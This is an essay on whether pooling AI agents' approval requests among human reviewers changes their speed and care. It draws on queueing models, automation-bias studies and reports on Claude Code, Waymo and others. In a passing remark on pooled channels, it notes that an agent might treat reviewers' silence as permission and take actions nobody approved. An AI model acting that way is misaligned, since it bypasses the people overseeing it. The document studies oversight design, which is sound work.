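Pooling queues reduces waiting time but may make people work more slowly, so it shortens the total time only if they don't slow down too much. Wang and Zhou derive the break-even point for two servers. They define d as a server's speed in the pooled queue divided by their speed with a dedicated queue. If d is 0.9, a reviewer who finishes ten requests an hour with a dedicated queue finishes nine in the pooled queue.

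### The break-even point for two servers

With dedicated queues, the average time in system is 1/(μ − λ), with μ for speed and λ for arrivals per server. For two servers who share a queue and work at speed dμ, the Erlang C formula gives

dμ / ((dμ + λ)(dμ − λ))

Pooling helps when this is less than 1/(μ − λ). Multiplying out and dividing by μ² turns the condition into

d² − (1 − ρ)d − ρ² > 0

Here ρ is the load with dedicated queues, λ/μ. The left side equals zero at only one positive value of d, and pooling helps if d is higher than that value:

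d > [1 − ρ + √((1 − ρ)² + 4ρ²)] / 2

| Load with dedicated queues | Break-even d | Extra time per job that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 24% |
| 80% | 0.91 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 5% |

Wang and Zhou prove that the break-even point is lowest at 40% load. If pooling reduces the speed of two servers by more than a fifth, it lengthens the average time at every load.

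At low load, there is little waiting for pooling to remove. Suppose two reviewers take six minutes per request and have a load of 10%. With dedicated queues, a request waits 40 seconds on average, so pooling can't save more than that. If the reviewers' speed drops by 10%, each review takes 40 seconds longer, which cancels the gain.

At high load, pooling can remove a lot of waiting, but the servers have little spare capacity. At 90% load, a 10% fall in speed uses up all their free time, and the queue grows without limit.

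The harm is much greater at high load. If the two reviewers become 10% slower when they pool, the average time at 10% load is only five seconds longer than with dedicated queues, so wrongly pooling a quiet team adds almost no delay. At 80% load the average is about 32 minutes instead of 30, and at 85% it is 62 instead of 40.

The problem at low load also disappears if only waiting time matters. At 10% load, two reviewers sharing a queue could work at less than half their former speed before requests waited longer than with dedicated queues. But an AI agent that cannot continue without an answer loses the review time as well as the waiting time.

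### What the measured slowdowns imply

When d is 0.9, close to the supermarket's figure, pooling two servers helps only at loads between about 11% and 79%. Wang and Zhou subtract their 10.7% estimate from 1 to get a d of 0.893, which gives a range of 12.4% to 76.9%. But their estimate is a difference in logarithms, and converting it exactly gives a d of almost 0.90.

The statistical uncertainty matters much more than this conversion. Within the 95% margin of error around Wang and Zhou's estimate, d ranges from about 0.84 to 0.96, so the load above which pooling does harm could be as low as 63% or as high as 91%.

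In the original simulated checkout, d was about 0.87. Two servers who slowed down this much would gain from pooling only at loads between about 16% and 71%. In the replications, d was about 0.99 for Long and Tong and about 1.01 for the second team, and at those values pooling helps at almost any load.

The formula also uses the same value of d at every load. If the slowdown disappears under heavy workloads, as Shunko and colleagues suggest, pooling would do harm mainly at lighter loads, where it adds only a few seconds of delay.

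The emergency department's 17% cannot go into the formula because it is a change in length of stay, not in working speed. If following up on a test result shortens a three-hour visit by half an hour, or 17%, but the physician still spends 30 minutes on the patient, d remains 1.

Even for cashiers the formula is an approximation, because it assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short jobs are common. Wang and Zhou found that the supermarket's times were close to lognormal, with most transactions near a typical length and a few very long ones. Waits are shorter when service times vary less, so pooling saves less time. In the extreme case where every job takes the same time, waits are about half as long, and the break-even d at 50% load rises from 0.81 to about 0.85. At 80% load it hardly changes.

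### Five slower reviewers

The five reviewers in the earlier example had a load of 80%, and pooling cut the average time in system from 30 minutes to 9.3. The table shows what happens if they work more slowly once they share a queue, while requests still arrive at 40 an hour.

| Fall in speed | Requests each can finish per hour | Load | Time in system, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80% | 9.3 min |
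| 5% | 9.5 | 84% | 11.4 min |
| 10% | 9 | 89% | 15.5 min |
| 15% | 8.5 | 94% | 27.6 min |
| 20% | 8 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A slowdown like the supermarket's would cancel about 30% of the gain, but pooling would still halve the time. The whole gain is gone when speed falls by about 15.5%, which brings the pooled queue's time up to 30 minutes. Each review then takes 7.1 minutes instead of six, and those extra 66 seconds are enough to cancel a saving of more than 20 minutes.

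Delays grow quickly near the limit. Losing the first 5% of speed adds about two minutes, while going from a 10% loss to a 15% loss adds 12 minutes. A team that pooled successfully at one level of demand could therefore face long delays after a modest increase in requests, even if its members slowed down no further.

A smaller slowdown cancels the gain from pooling if the dedicated queues are well run. Strict rotation would cut the time with dedicated queues to about 19 minutes, and a 12% fall in reviewers' speed would then be enough to make pooling worse. If sending each request to the shortest line cut that time to 12 minutes, pooling would break even at a 6% fall in speed.

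Good routing can leave pooling with almost no advantage. *Comparison of Policies for Routing Customers to Parallel Queueing Systems* analyses two groups of servers, each with its own queue, where customers cannot switch after joining. The best possible routing produces almost the same delays as a combined queue. In every simulated case, sending each customer to the queue with the shortest expected delay came close to this. Cao and colleagues therefore argue that dedicated queues could be worthwhile if they raise servers' productivity by more than the capacity they waste.

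### Whether larger pools can afford more slowdown

Five servers can lose more speed than two before pooling stops helping. The same queueing formulas give these break-even values of d:

| Load with dedicated queues | Two servers | Five servers | Lowest possible, however large the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
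| 90% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

A very large pool removes nearly all waiting, so time in system is little more than service time. Its servers can slow down until either service alone takes as long as waiting and service together did before, at d = 1 − ρ, or they can no longer keep up with arrivals, at d = ρ. Extra servers therefore help most at moderate load, where both limits are far away.

These figures compare one pool with a separate queue for every server. Merging teams that already share queues saves less waiting. In the earlier comparison of 50 call-centre agents at 80% load, agents in a single pool could work almost 20% slower before individual queues were as fast. Compared with five teams of ten, the kind of arrangement that Jouini and colleagues study, the single pool loses its advantage if its agents work about 11% slower.

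Pool size also matters when customers can see the line and leave. *Chasing Tails* (2026) simulates such systems with servers who don't slow down. At loads of up to 100%, dedicated queues left customers better off overall in 30% of scenarios, so pooling had no gain there for a slowdown to cancel. Dedicated queues did especially well with two servers.

The advantage of a larger pool could disappear if people loaf more in larger groups. The shouting students gave 82% of their solo effort with one imagined partner and 74% with five. If reviewers' speed fell by the same proportions, a pair at 50% load would barely gain from pooling, while a group of six would gain comfortably. At 80% load, neither group would gain from pooling, and the six could not keep up with their requests. Shouting is a poor model for reviewing, so these figures only illustrate how the two effects of group size could work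 against each other.

Economic models also predict less effort in larger groups. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes a team whose members divide the value of their output equally but each bear the full burden of their own effort. In a team of six, a member receives a sixth of the value their effort creates, so self-interested members do much less than would be best for the team, and even less as the team grows. Salaried reviewers don't divide their output this way, but larger pools also weaken the reward for speed in the model by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, where servers receive a fixed wage and want free time. At 80% load, extra effort that would gain a server one minute of free time with a dedicated queue gains 33 seconds in a pool of two and 19 seconds in a pool of five.

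Data from software teams fit this prediction but have other explanations. *Understanding the group dynamics and success of teams* (2014) counts how often team members upload changes to a shared project, and finds that the average per member falls as teams grow. The pattern was much the same in busy and quiet teams. However, the most active member still did far more than an equal share of the work. Larger teams may include more occasional contributors, which would lower the average even if nobody cut back because others joined.

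Neither the supermarket study nor the simulated checkout varied the number of servers who shared a line, so there is no evidence from queues on how the slowdown changes with that number. A manager who wants to pool ten reviewers cannot assume that the slowdown would stay at the supermarket's 10%.

### When a growing line makes people work faster

The break-even formula leaves out that human servers also tend to work faster when more people are waiting. In *Impact of Behavioral Factors on Performance of Multi‐Server Queueing Systems*, Do, Shunko and colleagues (2018) model both this speedup and loafing in a shared queue. They derive thresholds beyond which parallel queues outperform a single queue on the number of customers in line and the average wait.

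In Do and colleagues' model, hurrying shortens the queue in two ways. It directly raises the servers' average speed. It also has an indirect effect they call smoothing, which presumably means that servers work fastest when the line is longest and so keep it from growing very long. This would reduce waiting compared with a constant pace, even at the same average speed.

Wang and Zhou also prove that a break-even value of d still exists when speed depends on the length of the line, but they give no simple formula for it. For a rough estimate based on the supermarket data, suppose two reviewers speed up as the cashiers did, by about 9% with one request waiting, 16% with two, and up to 26% with five or more. If enough requests arrive to keep them busy 80% of the time at their unhurried pace, the break-even d falls from 0.91 to about 0.84. Loafing could then slow them by about 16%, instead of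 9%, before pooling did harm.

Hurrying helps the pool because when loafing makes the line grow, the longer line makes everyone work faster, which partly offsets the slowdown. The calculation favors pooling, however, because it assumes that two requests in a shared line put as much pressure on each reviewer as two in a line of their own. If reviewers count only half the shared line as theirs, or ignore it as Ben did, they will speed up less.

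The protection may also fail at very high loads, because exhausted workers slowed down again in some of the studies Kagan reviews. With five reviewers at 90% load, an 8% loss of speed to loafing already cancels the gain from pooling, so even slight fatigue would make requests wait longer than with dedicated queues.

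## Slower work and less careful work are different things

The break-even calculations treat a job as done when the server finishes it, regardless of the quality of the result. *Care* means how thoroughly someone does a job. Researchers can measure it by counting the errors a worker makes or fails to catch, and the time a job takes is a poor substitute for that count.

Suppose four people each review 100 requests from AI agents, and ten of each person's requests contain a command that would destroy data the company needs.

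| Reviewer | Time per request | Dangerous commands caught | How the reviewer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 9 min | 9 of 10 | Opens every file the agent wants to change |
| Dev | 9 min | 4 of 10 | Reads the news between paragraphs |
| Emil | 3 min | 9 of 10 | Wrote the software and knows where the risks are |
| Farah | 3 min | 4 of 10 | Approves anything with a sensible summary |

Carla works at about the same speed as Dev, and Emil at about the same speed as Farah, but Carla and Emil are more careful. Timing alone therefore wouldn't show who is careful. Counting the dangerous commands each reviewer catches isn't quite enough either, because a reviewer who refused every request would catch all ten. Refusing a harmless request must also count as an error.

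If reviewers take 10% longer once they share a queue, they may have become more like Carla or more like Dev. At the Shanghai supermarket, a slow transaction only wasted time, because the cashiers almost never made mistakes at any speed. But a reviewer who takes an extra minute might catch an error. Studies of speed can therefore show how long requests will take and when pooling stops saving time, but not how many bad requests reviewers approve.

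The few queue studies that looked at both speed and care provide little evidence about care. A drop in care would have had to be large to show up in the Californian hospital's records, and Kagan's comparison of visible and hidden queues was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change in errors. In the 2024 experiments by Song, Armony and Roels, people with dedicated queues worked faster than those in pooled queues and at least as well, so the people in pooled queues apparently weren't using the extra time to do better work.

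Faster reviews can also create more work than they save, and timing the reviews alone won't show this. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper about measuring the time that AI saves, describes an experiment in which the reviewers appear to have been AI models rather than people. They checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. By the experiment's own figures, each hasty review saved 21 minutes of checking and caused an average of 135 minutes of repairs later.

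Researchers measure speed much more often than errors, partly because every job has a duration, while an error can be spotted only if somebody knows the right answer. Rare errors also take a lot of rechecking to find. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that anyone who wants to skip review should first collect about 3/q error-free audits, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of a reviewer's approvals are wrong, a manager would need to recheck about 300 of them and find no mistakes. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

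### Hurrying to get the next customer

In theory, pooling can make people work faster and do worse work, the opposite of the slowdown expected from loafing. Wang, Yang, Cui, Ülkü and Zhou show this in *Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services*, which models services whose quality increases with the time a worker spends on each customer. The workers in the model earn bonuses for both satisfied customers and the number of customers served.

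In the model, each worker chooses a speed that maximizes

(customers served per hour) × (V − αμ − cW − e/μ)

V is what the service would be worth if working fast did no harm, and μ is again the number of customers the worker could finish in an hour. Quality is V − αμ, so α is the quality lost for each extra customer per hour. W is the average wait, and c is the customer's loss from each hour of waiting. The last term, e/μ, is the worker's effort per customer, which rises as service takes longer.

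A worker with a dedicated queue serves the same number of customers at any speed. Working faster shortens the wait and saves effort but lowers quality, so the worker chooses a speed that balances these effects. V, which the worker collects from each customer, doesn't affect that choice because the total is the same at any speed.

In a pooled queue, the faster of two workers gets more of the customers, as Ana did, and earns a bonus for each one. The bonus grows with V. Pooling also weakens one reason to hurry, because customers wait less anyway. If V is high enough, the incentive to get extra customers outweighs this effect, and both workers speed up. Because both do, neither gets more customers than before, but every customer gets more hurried service.

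Suppose two reviewers each receive eight requests an hour, α is 1, and c and e are both 4. The equations in the online appendix imply that, with dedicated queues, each reviewer chooses a speed of ten requests an hour, and requests wait 24 minutes on average. The table shows what happens when the reviewers pool their queues.

| V | Speed each chooses, pooled | Average wait, pooled | Quality, dedicated | Quality, pooled | Quality minus cost of waiting, dedicated | Quality minus cost of waiting, pooled |
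|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.4 per hour | 17 min | 10.0 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 10.3 per hour | 9 min | 20.0 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| 40 | 12.0 per hour | 4 min | 30.0 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 27.8 |

When V is 20, the reviewers slow down and quality improves. When V is 30, they speed up a little, and the shorter wait more than makes up for the small loss of quality. When V is 40, the shorter wait no longer makes up for the loss of quality. The reviewers are slightly worse off too, because their bonuses depend on how satisfied people are. A manager who looked only at the average wait, which drops from 24 minutes to four, would call the change a success.

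Wang, Yang and colleagues propose that workers who share customers should also share part of their bonuses. Each worker pays a fixed amount per customer into a common pot, which the workers split equally. This reduces the reward for taking a customer from a colleague. In the example with V at 40, a contribution of about 12.5 points per request would bring the reviewers back to ten requests an hour. Requests would wait about 11 minutes, and quality minus the cost of waiting would rise to 29.3, higher than with either type of queue alone. If the contribution is too large, the workers become too slow.

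Gilbert and Weng's operators, by contrast, worked more slowly in a common queue because their separate queues sent more jobs to whoever was faster, whereas each dedicated queue in this model receives a fixed number of jobs. Pooling therefore gives workers more reason to hurry only if dedicated queues didn't already give them a stronger one.

The model is an argument about incentives and involved no real workers. The Shanghai cashiers were slower when they shared a line, despite their bonuses. Reviewers on a fixed salary have no bonus, but a manager who ranks them by how many requests they close gives them a similar reason to hurry. Such a ranking would probably do more harm than the bonus in the model, which also rewards quality.

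### When two people check the same work

Psychologists have measured care more directly in work that consists of looking for errors. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people handled several tasks at once, including monitoring an automated system and cross-checking it for failures. Some participants did this alone, and others had a partner who monitored the same system. Some of those with partners understood that only the team's performance would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance.

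People who shared the monitoring and didn't expect individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, the team did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than a single person.

The same can happen when people check one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a study by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. The second person could see that the first made almost no mistakes. Over time, the second person checked less and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

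Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch then replaced the first checker with a robot. In their experiment, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small window over them with the mouse to bring each part into focus, which let the software record how much of each board they looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards with red marks on the defects that a robot arm had supposedly found. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five in the last 80.

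| | Alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number found of the five defects the robot missed | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Share of each picture uncovered | About 90% | About 90% |
| Time per picture, first 80 pictures | About 19 s | About 19 s |
| Time per picture, last 80 pictures | About 11 s | About 11 s |

The students who worked with the robot spent as much time and uncovered as much of the boards as the others, but they found about a fifth fewer of these defects. Both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what it revealed, much as pilots in an earlier study looked at a display without noticing that it showed the wrong mode. If so, even a detailed record of someone's activity might not show that they have become less careful.

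The evidence is fairly weak, though. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The groups also differed in how often they had something to find. Students who worked alone came across a defect in about one picture in four, while those with the robot saw 240 pictures without an unmarked defect. People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare (the low-prevalence effect). This effect, rather than leaving the work to a partner, may explain why the students missed defects. A third group, working alone on boards with equally rare defects, would help separate the two explanations.

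### Why double-checking is not pooling

*Redundancy* means having several people check the same job, so one may catch what another misses. In a pooled queue, one worker takes each request and nobody else looks at it.

A loss of care does more harm in a pool, where only one person checks each request. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests. If sharing the work made reviewers catch 25% fewer, as in Cymek's experiments, each would catch 67.5%. Two people who checked every request independently would together miss about 11%, almost the same as one careful reviewer. In a pooled queue, 32.5% would get through, more than three times as many as one careful reviewer would miss.

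But people who share a queue have less reason to become careless. A participant in Cymek's experiments could skip a cross-check and hope that the partner would make it, whereas a reviewer who has opened a request from the shared queue knows that their answer will be final. That reviewer has less need to be quick, since colleagues can take the next request, but has just as much reason to read this one properly. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of how pooling would affect care, and the true effect could well be much smaller.

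The effect of individual feedback is more likely to carry over. People seem to be more careful when they expect somebody to look at their own results, and this is possible in a pooled queue because each answer comes from one person. As with the cashiers' till records, recording who gave each answer isn't enough unless somebody also checks the work.

The results on checkers with a good record probably apply to reviewers too, because an AI agent whose requests are nearly always harmless puts its reviewer in the position of someone who checks after an almost perfect colleague. The reviewer may lose interest whether the requests come from a shared queue or a personal one. If a team became careless after pooling its queues, a manager would need to find out whether the AI system had also become more reliable in the meantime, since that could explain the change.

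Some organizations have to use redundancy. Article 14 of the European AI Act, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires "separate verification by at least two natural persons", with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separation matters because a second person who can see the first one's verdict may check less. Cymek's results suggest that even separate checks could add little if nobody looks at how each person performs.

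### Errors people make with automated aids

People who use an automated aid can become worse at the cases it gets wrong, even if it helps them on average. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an experiment that compared people's responses to the same events with and without an aid that was right 88% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 88.7% with the aid and 83.7% without it. On the six events where the aid failed, people with it were right 65% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. Psychologists call this overreliance *automation bias*. People may miss a problem that the aid doesn't report, or follow its advice when other information contradicts it.

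Accountability, the expectation that one may have to explain one's work and face consequences for it, sometimes reduces these errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also found less of this bias when people had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites that study as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

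The results were less encouraging for professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because they already felt accountable, as most people do in a job where mistakes can kill. Pilots who said they felt accountable did do better, but the feeling may not have been the cause, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

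Reminding people that they are responsible can also fail when they work with AI systems. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) describes a study of hiring decisions in which stressing users' responsibility for the decision did not make them rely on the AI any less.

Experiments may also exaggerate how careless professional reviewers would be. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks that fitted their own work. Five of the nine studies with it recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The survey concludes that much of the bias could come from a lack of incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

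The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants that fits this explanation. People labelling data with an AI system's help were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. So a reviewer who can approve a request with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it may approve too many requests, and this too would happen with either type of queue.

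### Answering for results or for how one decided

A manager can hold a reviewer accountable for results, such as whether an approved command did any damage (*outcome accountability*), or for how they decided, such as which files they opened before approving the command (*process accountability*). Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that whether accountability reduces people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse depends on what people have to answer for, and to whom.

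In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. They must also respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree with it.

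In laboratory experiments, holding people accountable for their method (process accountability) has usually worked better than holding them accountable for their results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists studies in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and put less money into failing projects. One proposed reason is that outcome accountability is more stressful, because people can be blamed for bad luck even when they know their method was sound. Another is that people who are told to make accurate judgements aren't necessarily told how to make them.

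Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organizations. In most of the experiments, people didn't know which procedures the evaluators preferred, so they tried to think in a way they could defend to anyone. Employees usually know the approved procedure and may follow it without thinking. For example, a reviewer who must tick five boxes before approving a request can tick them all without reading the request. The experimenters may also have treated people more respectfully when they asked about methods, often in an interview, than when they only scored results.

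Outcome accountability worked better in a much longer experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their method, both or neither. Over ten months they could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether Russia would annex more of Ukraine by a certain date. Accountable forecasters did better than those who answered for neither. Those who answered for accuracy outperformed those who answered for method, and the gap grew with time. But people who answered for their method were better at sharing what they knew, and their explanations helped others make more accurate forecasts.

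Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, and over ten months they can learn from that feedback. People who review requests may get very little of it. Suppose only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that Carla still misses one dangerous request in ten while Farah misses six in ten. After 1,000 requests each, Carla has a 90% chance of a record without any damage, and Farah has a 55% chance. A manager who judged them by outcomes would often see no difference. Outcome accountability works better when errors are common or when somebody rechecks a sample of the answers. With process accountability, the manager could notice the difference much sooner, provided they ask what Farah actually looked at.

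### Recent experiments with people who use AI

Accountability can make people trust AI less without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Some learned that a member of the research team would review how they used the AI. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who didn't expect a review switched to its recommendation 79% of the time. Those who expected one switched about seven percentage points less often, and they performed worse because they were rejecting advice that was mostly right.

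Pay depended only on performance in both groups, so the participants gave up money to look less dependent on the AI. They presumably guessed that the researchers would disapprove of relying on it, which fits Tetlock's warning about audiences whose views people know or think they know. They also expected to be reviewed on how much they used the AI, not how well they used it. A manager who monitors how often reviewers agree with an AI agent could have the same effect, leading reviewers to refuse more harmless requests.

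*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) compared writing programs with only an AI assistant to writing them with an AI assistant and a human partner. People felt most responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them when their partner could see the same AI conversation. They also used less AI-generated code when they had a partner. These partners could watch each other work, unlike those in Cymek's monitoring experiments, so a lapse would have been visible.

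*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asked people to imagine approving loans with either an AI system or a human colleague, and to say how responsible they would be if things went badly. It argues that people take more responsibility when their partner is an AI. If so, sharing a queue with human colleagues may weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility more than receiving the request from an AI agent does.

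Neither of these studies measured how many errors people caught, and people who feel responsible can still miss errors. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot felt as responsible for the task as those who worked alone, but they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed.

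## Does pooling AI agents' help requests lower the care each one gets?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Nobody owns a pooled request while it waits.
2. Overseers can vary how hard they try without anybody noticing.
3. People who feel less ownership try less hard.
4. Overseers who try less hard miss more errors.

If all four hold, a team that pools its agents' requests will approve dangerous requests more often. No published study seems to have tested this directly by giving some overseers of AI agents a pooled queue and others dedicated ones. The indirect evidence supports the argument fairly well for unclaimed requests when overseers can choose which ones to take, but much less well once a named person has opened a request.

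### How help requests reach people

Coding agents usually send their requests to whoever started them, so each user has a dedicated queue, and nobody else will answer if that user doesn't. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a figure of 97% (Anthropic, 2026).

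Since August 2026, an AI classifier has made most of these decisions by default in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks a risky action, the agent tries another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approvals. People on these plans therefore get fewer requests than before, and a larger share of them are probably difficult.

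An agent's requests can also go to someone other than the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose prototype sent an agent's sensitive actions to Slack, a workplace chat service, for a human to review. He dropped the prototype when the classifier came out. Such a channel is a pooled queue if several people watch it and any of them may answer.

Companies seem to have published little about how they divide AI agents' help requests among staff. The debate has focused more on which requests need a human. Microsoft, for example, argues that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

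Driverless vehicles are a much clearer example of pooling. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote workers who help their vehicles. These workers mostly give advice rather than drive. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has about 70 *remote assistants* on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't watch the vehicles continuously. When a vehicle's software is uncertain about something, it sends a question, which is routed automatically to a free assistant with the right certification. Answers take seconds on average. The assistant then returns to what Waymo, in its reply to Markey, called a "general pool", and the next question may come from any other vehicle. Tesla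 also has a queue for help requests, and software makes every connection, so its operators cannot choose a vehicle from the queue.

### Before anyone claims a request

A pooled request has no owner while it waits. This matters more when overseers can choose what to work on. At Waymo and Tesla they can't, so nobody can skip the awkward requests, but people can still cause delays by working slowly or taking breaks. Waymo lets tired assistants log out at any time, and its software gives their tasks to others. This is a sensible way to manage fatigue, though in principle somebody could use it to avoid a difficult question.

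In a chat channel, everyone can see a difficult request and leave it for somebody else. Suppose the five reviewers get 40 requests an hour, of which 36 are single commands that take three minutes and four are plans that take 33. The average is still six minutes and the load is still 80%. If everybody takes the commands first, the plans wait about 1.6 times as long as they would in order of arrival, and the commands about a third as long. (The formula behind these figures is only approximate for several servers.)

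A request may also sit unanswered because each reviewer expects another to take it. Chan found no such delay among pairs of emergency physicians, but the physicians worked side by side. Five people watching a channel from different places can't tell whether a colleague has already started reading a request.

Neglect of this kind mainly affects speed, but it also affects care if the agent treats silence as permission, because it then takes actions that nobody approved. In Besanson's design, an order lapses if nobody decides on it within ten minutes, so the company misses a purchase, but neglect cannot let a bad one through. Aurora's trucks likewise make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if no specialist responds.

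### After someone claims it

Once a reviewer opens a request, that reviewer owns it, just as in a dedicated queue. The care it gets may then depend on whether anyone can tell how hard the reviewer tried.

Managers in the driverless-vehicle industry can tell quite a lot about how each worker handles help requests. Aurora links each recorded session to the specialist's user ID. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, records its assistants' screens and regularly reviews each person's performance. When it finds a session that someone could have handled better, it discusses the session with them and builds a simulation of the event for training. Tesla's team leads audit randomly chosen requests to check whether the operator did the right thing. Waymo measures each assistant's correctness and handling time. If an assistant makes a mistake, it immediately suspends their certification until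 they have had more training.

These descriptions come from the companies themselves, which had good reason to make their supervision look thorough. Still, the descriptions show that each worker's effort can stay visible in a pool. A developer who approves commands from their own agent probably gets much less scrutiny than these pooled workers, because usually nobody else sees the prompts. Sole ownership of requests therefore doesn't guarantee close supervision.

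Waymo's measure of handling time could do harm, though, because an assistant judged on speed as well as correctness has a reason to hurry. Hurrying does no harm on the many questions where a quick answer is also the right one.

Waymo's assistants may also feel dispensable for a reason unrelated to their colleagues. The company told Markey that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before anyone answers. An assistant whose answers usually arrive too late to matter may stop thinking hard about them, and would have the same reason to stop if they served the same few vehicles every day.

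Pooling weakens one kind of accountability even when every answer has a name attached. Suppose Farah approves a careless plan on Monday and the AI agent needs help with the consequences on Tuesday. If she has her own queue, that request comes back to her. In a pool of five, a colleague has a four in five chance of getting it, and she may never find out that she made a mistake. The call-centre agents who hung up on customers benefited in the same way, because a colleague would probably take the customer's next call.

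### Whether sole owners take more care

Anthropic's data suggest that developers who oversee their own agents often aren't among the most careful reviewers. We would expect them to be if ownership made people careful.

An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence of this. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, somebody who approves 97 is being too strict, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for routine commands. An experiment it commissioned is more informative. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, each in their own session. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

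The testers could not have been leaving the work to a colleague, because nobody else could have stopped these commands. But they were not working on their own projects, and they may have felt little ownership of code the vendor had set up for the study. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Nobody shared a queue in the experiment, so we cannot tell from it whether pooled reviewers would have done even worse.

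It does suggest that reviewers may already take so little care that pooling requests could not reduce it much. In Cymek's monitoring experiments, people who shared the work found 25% fewer failures. If the testers' rate fell by the same proportion, they would catch about 10% of dangerous commands instead of 14%. For a manager with reviewers like these, the low catch rate is a bigger problem than the design of the queue.

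People can also be much more critical of one kind of request than another while their ownership stays the same. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. Some presumably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they found a danger in it, but they must at least have read the plan to have that preference.

Owning the agent's task may even make people less careful with its requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. A developer who wants the work finished has a reason to approve requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends that the person who oversees an agent should not also benefit from the output they approve.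 The Californian physicians were in a different position because sending a patient home sooner usually benefited the patient too.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* offers slightly more support for the idea that ownership matters, since people felt more responsible when working with an AI than with a colleague. But they were rating an imagined case with only one partner, so the experiment does not show what happens when any of four colleagues could have answered the same request.

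The claim that weaker ownership lowers effort has the least support of the four premises in this setting. It was doubtful even in the queue studies, because a stronger sense of ownership slowed people down in the 2024 experiments by Song, Armony and Roels.

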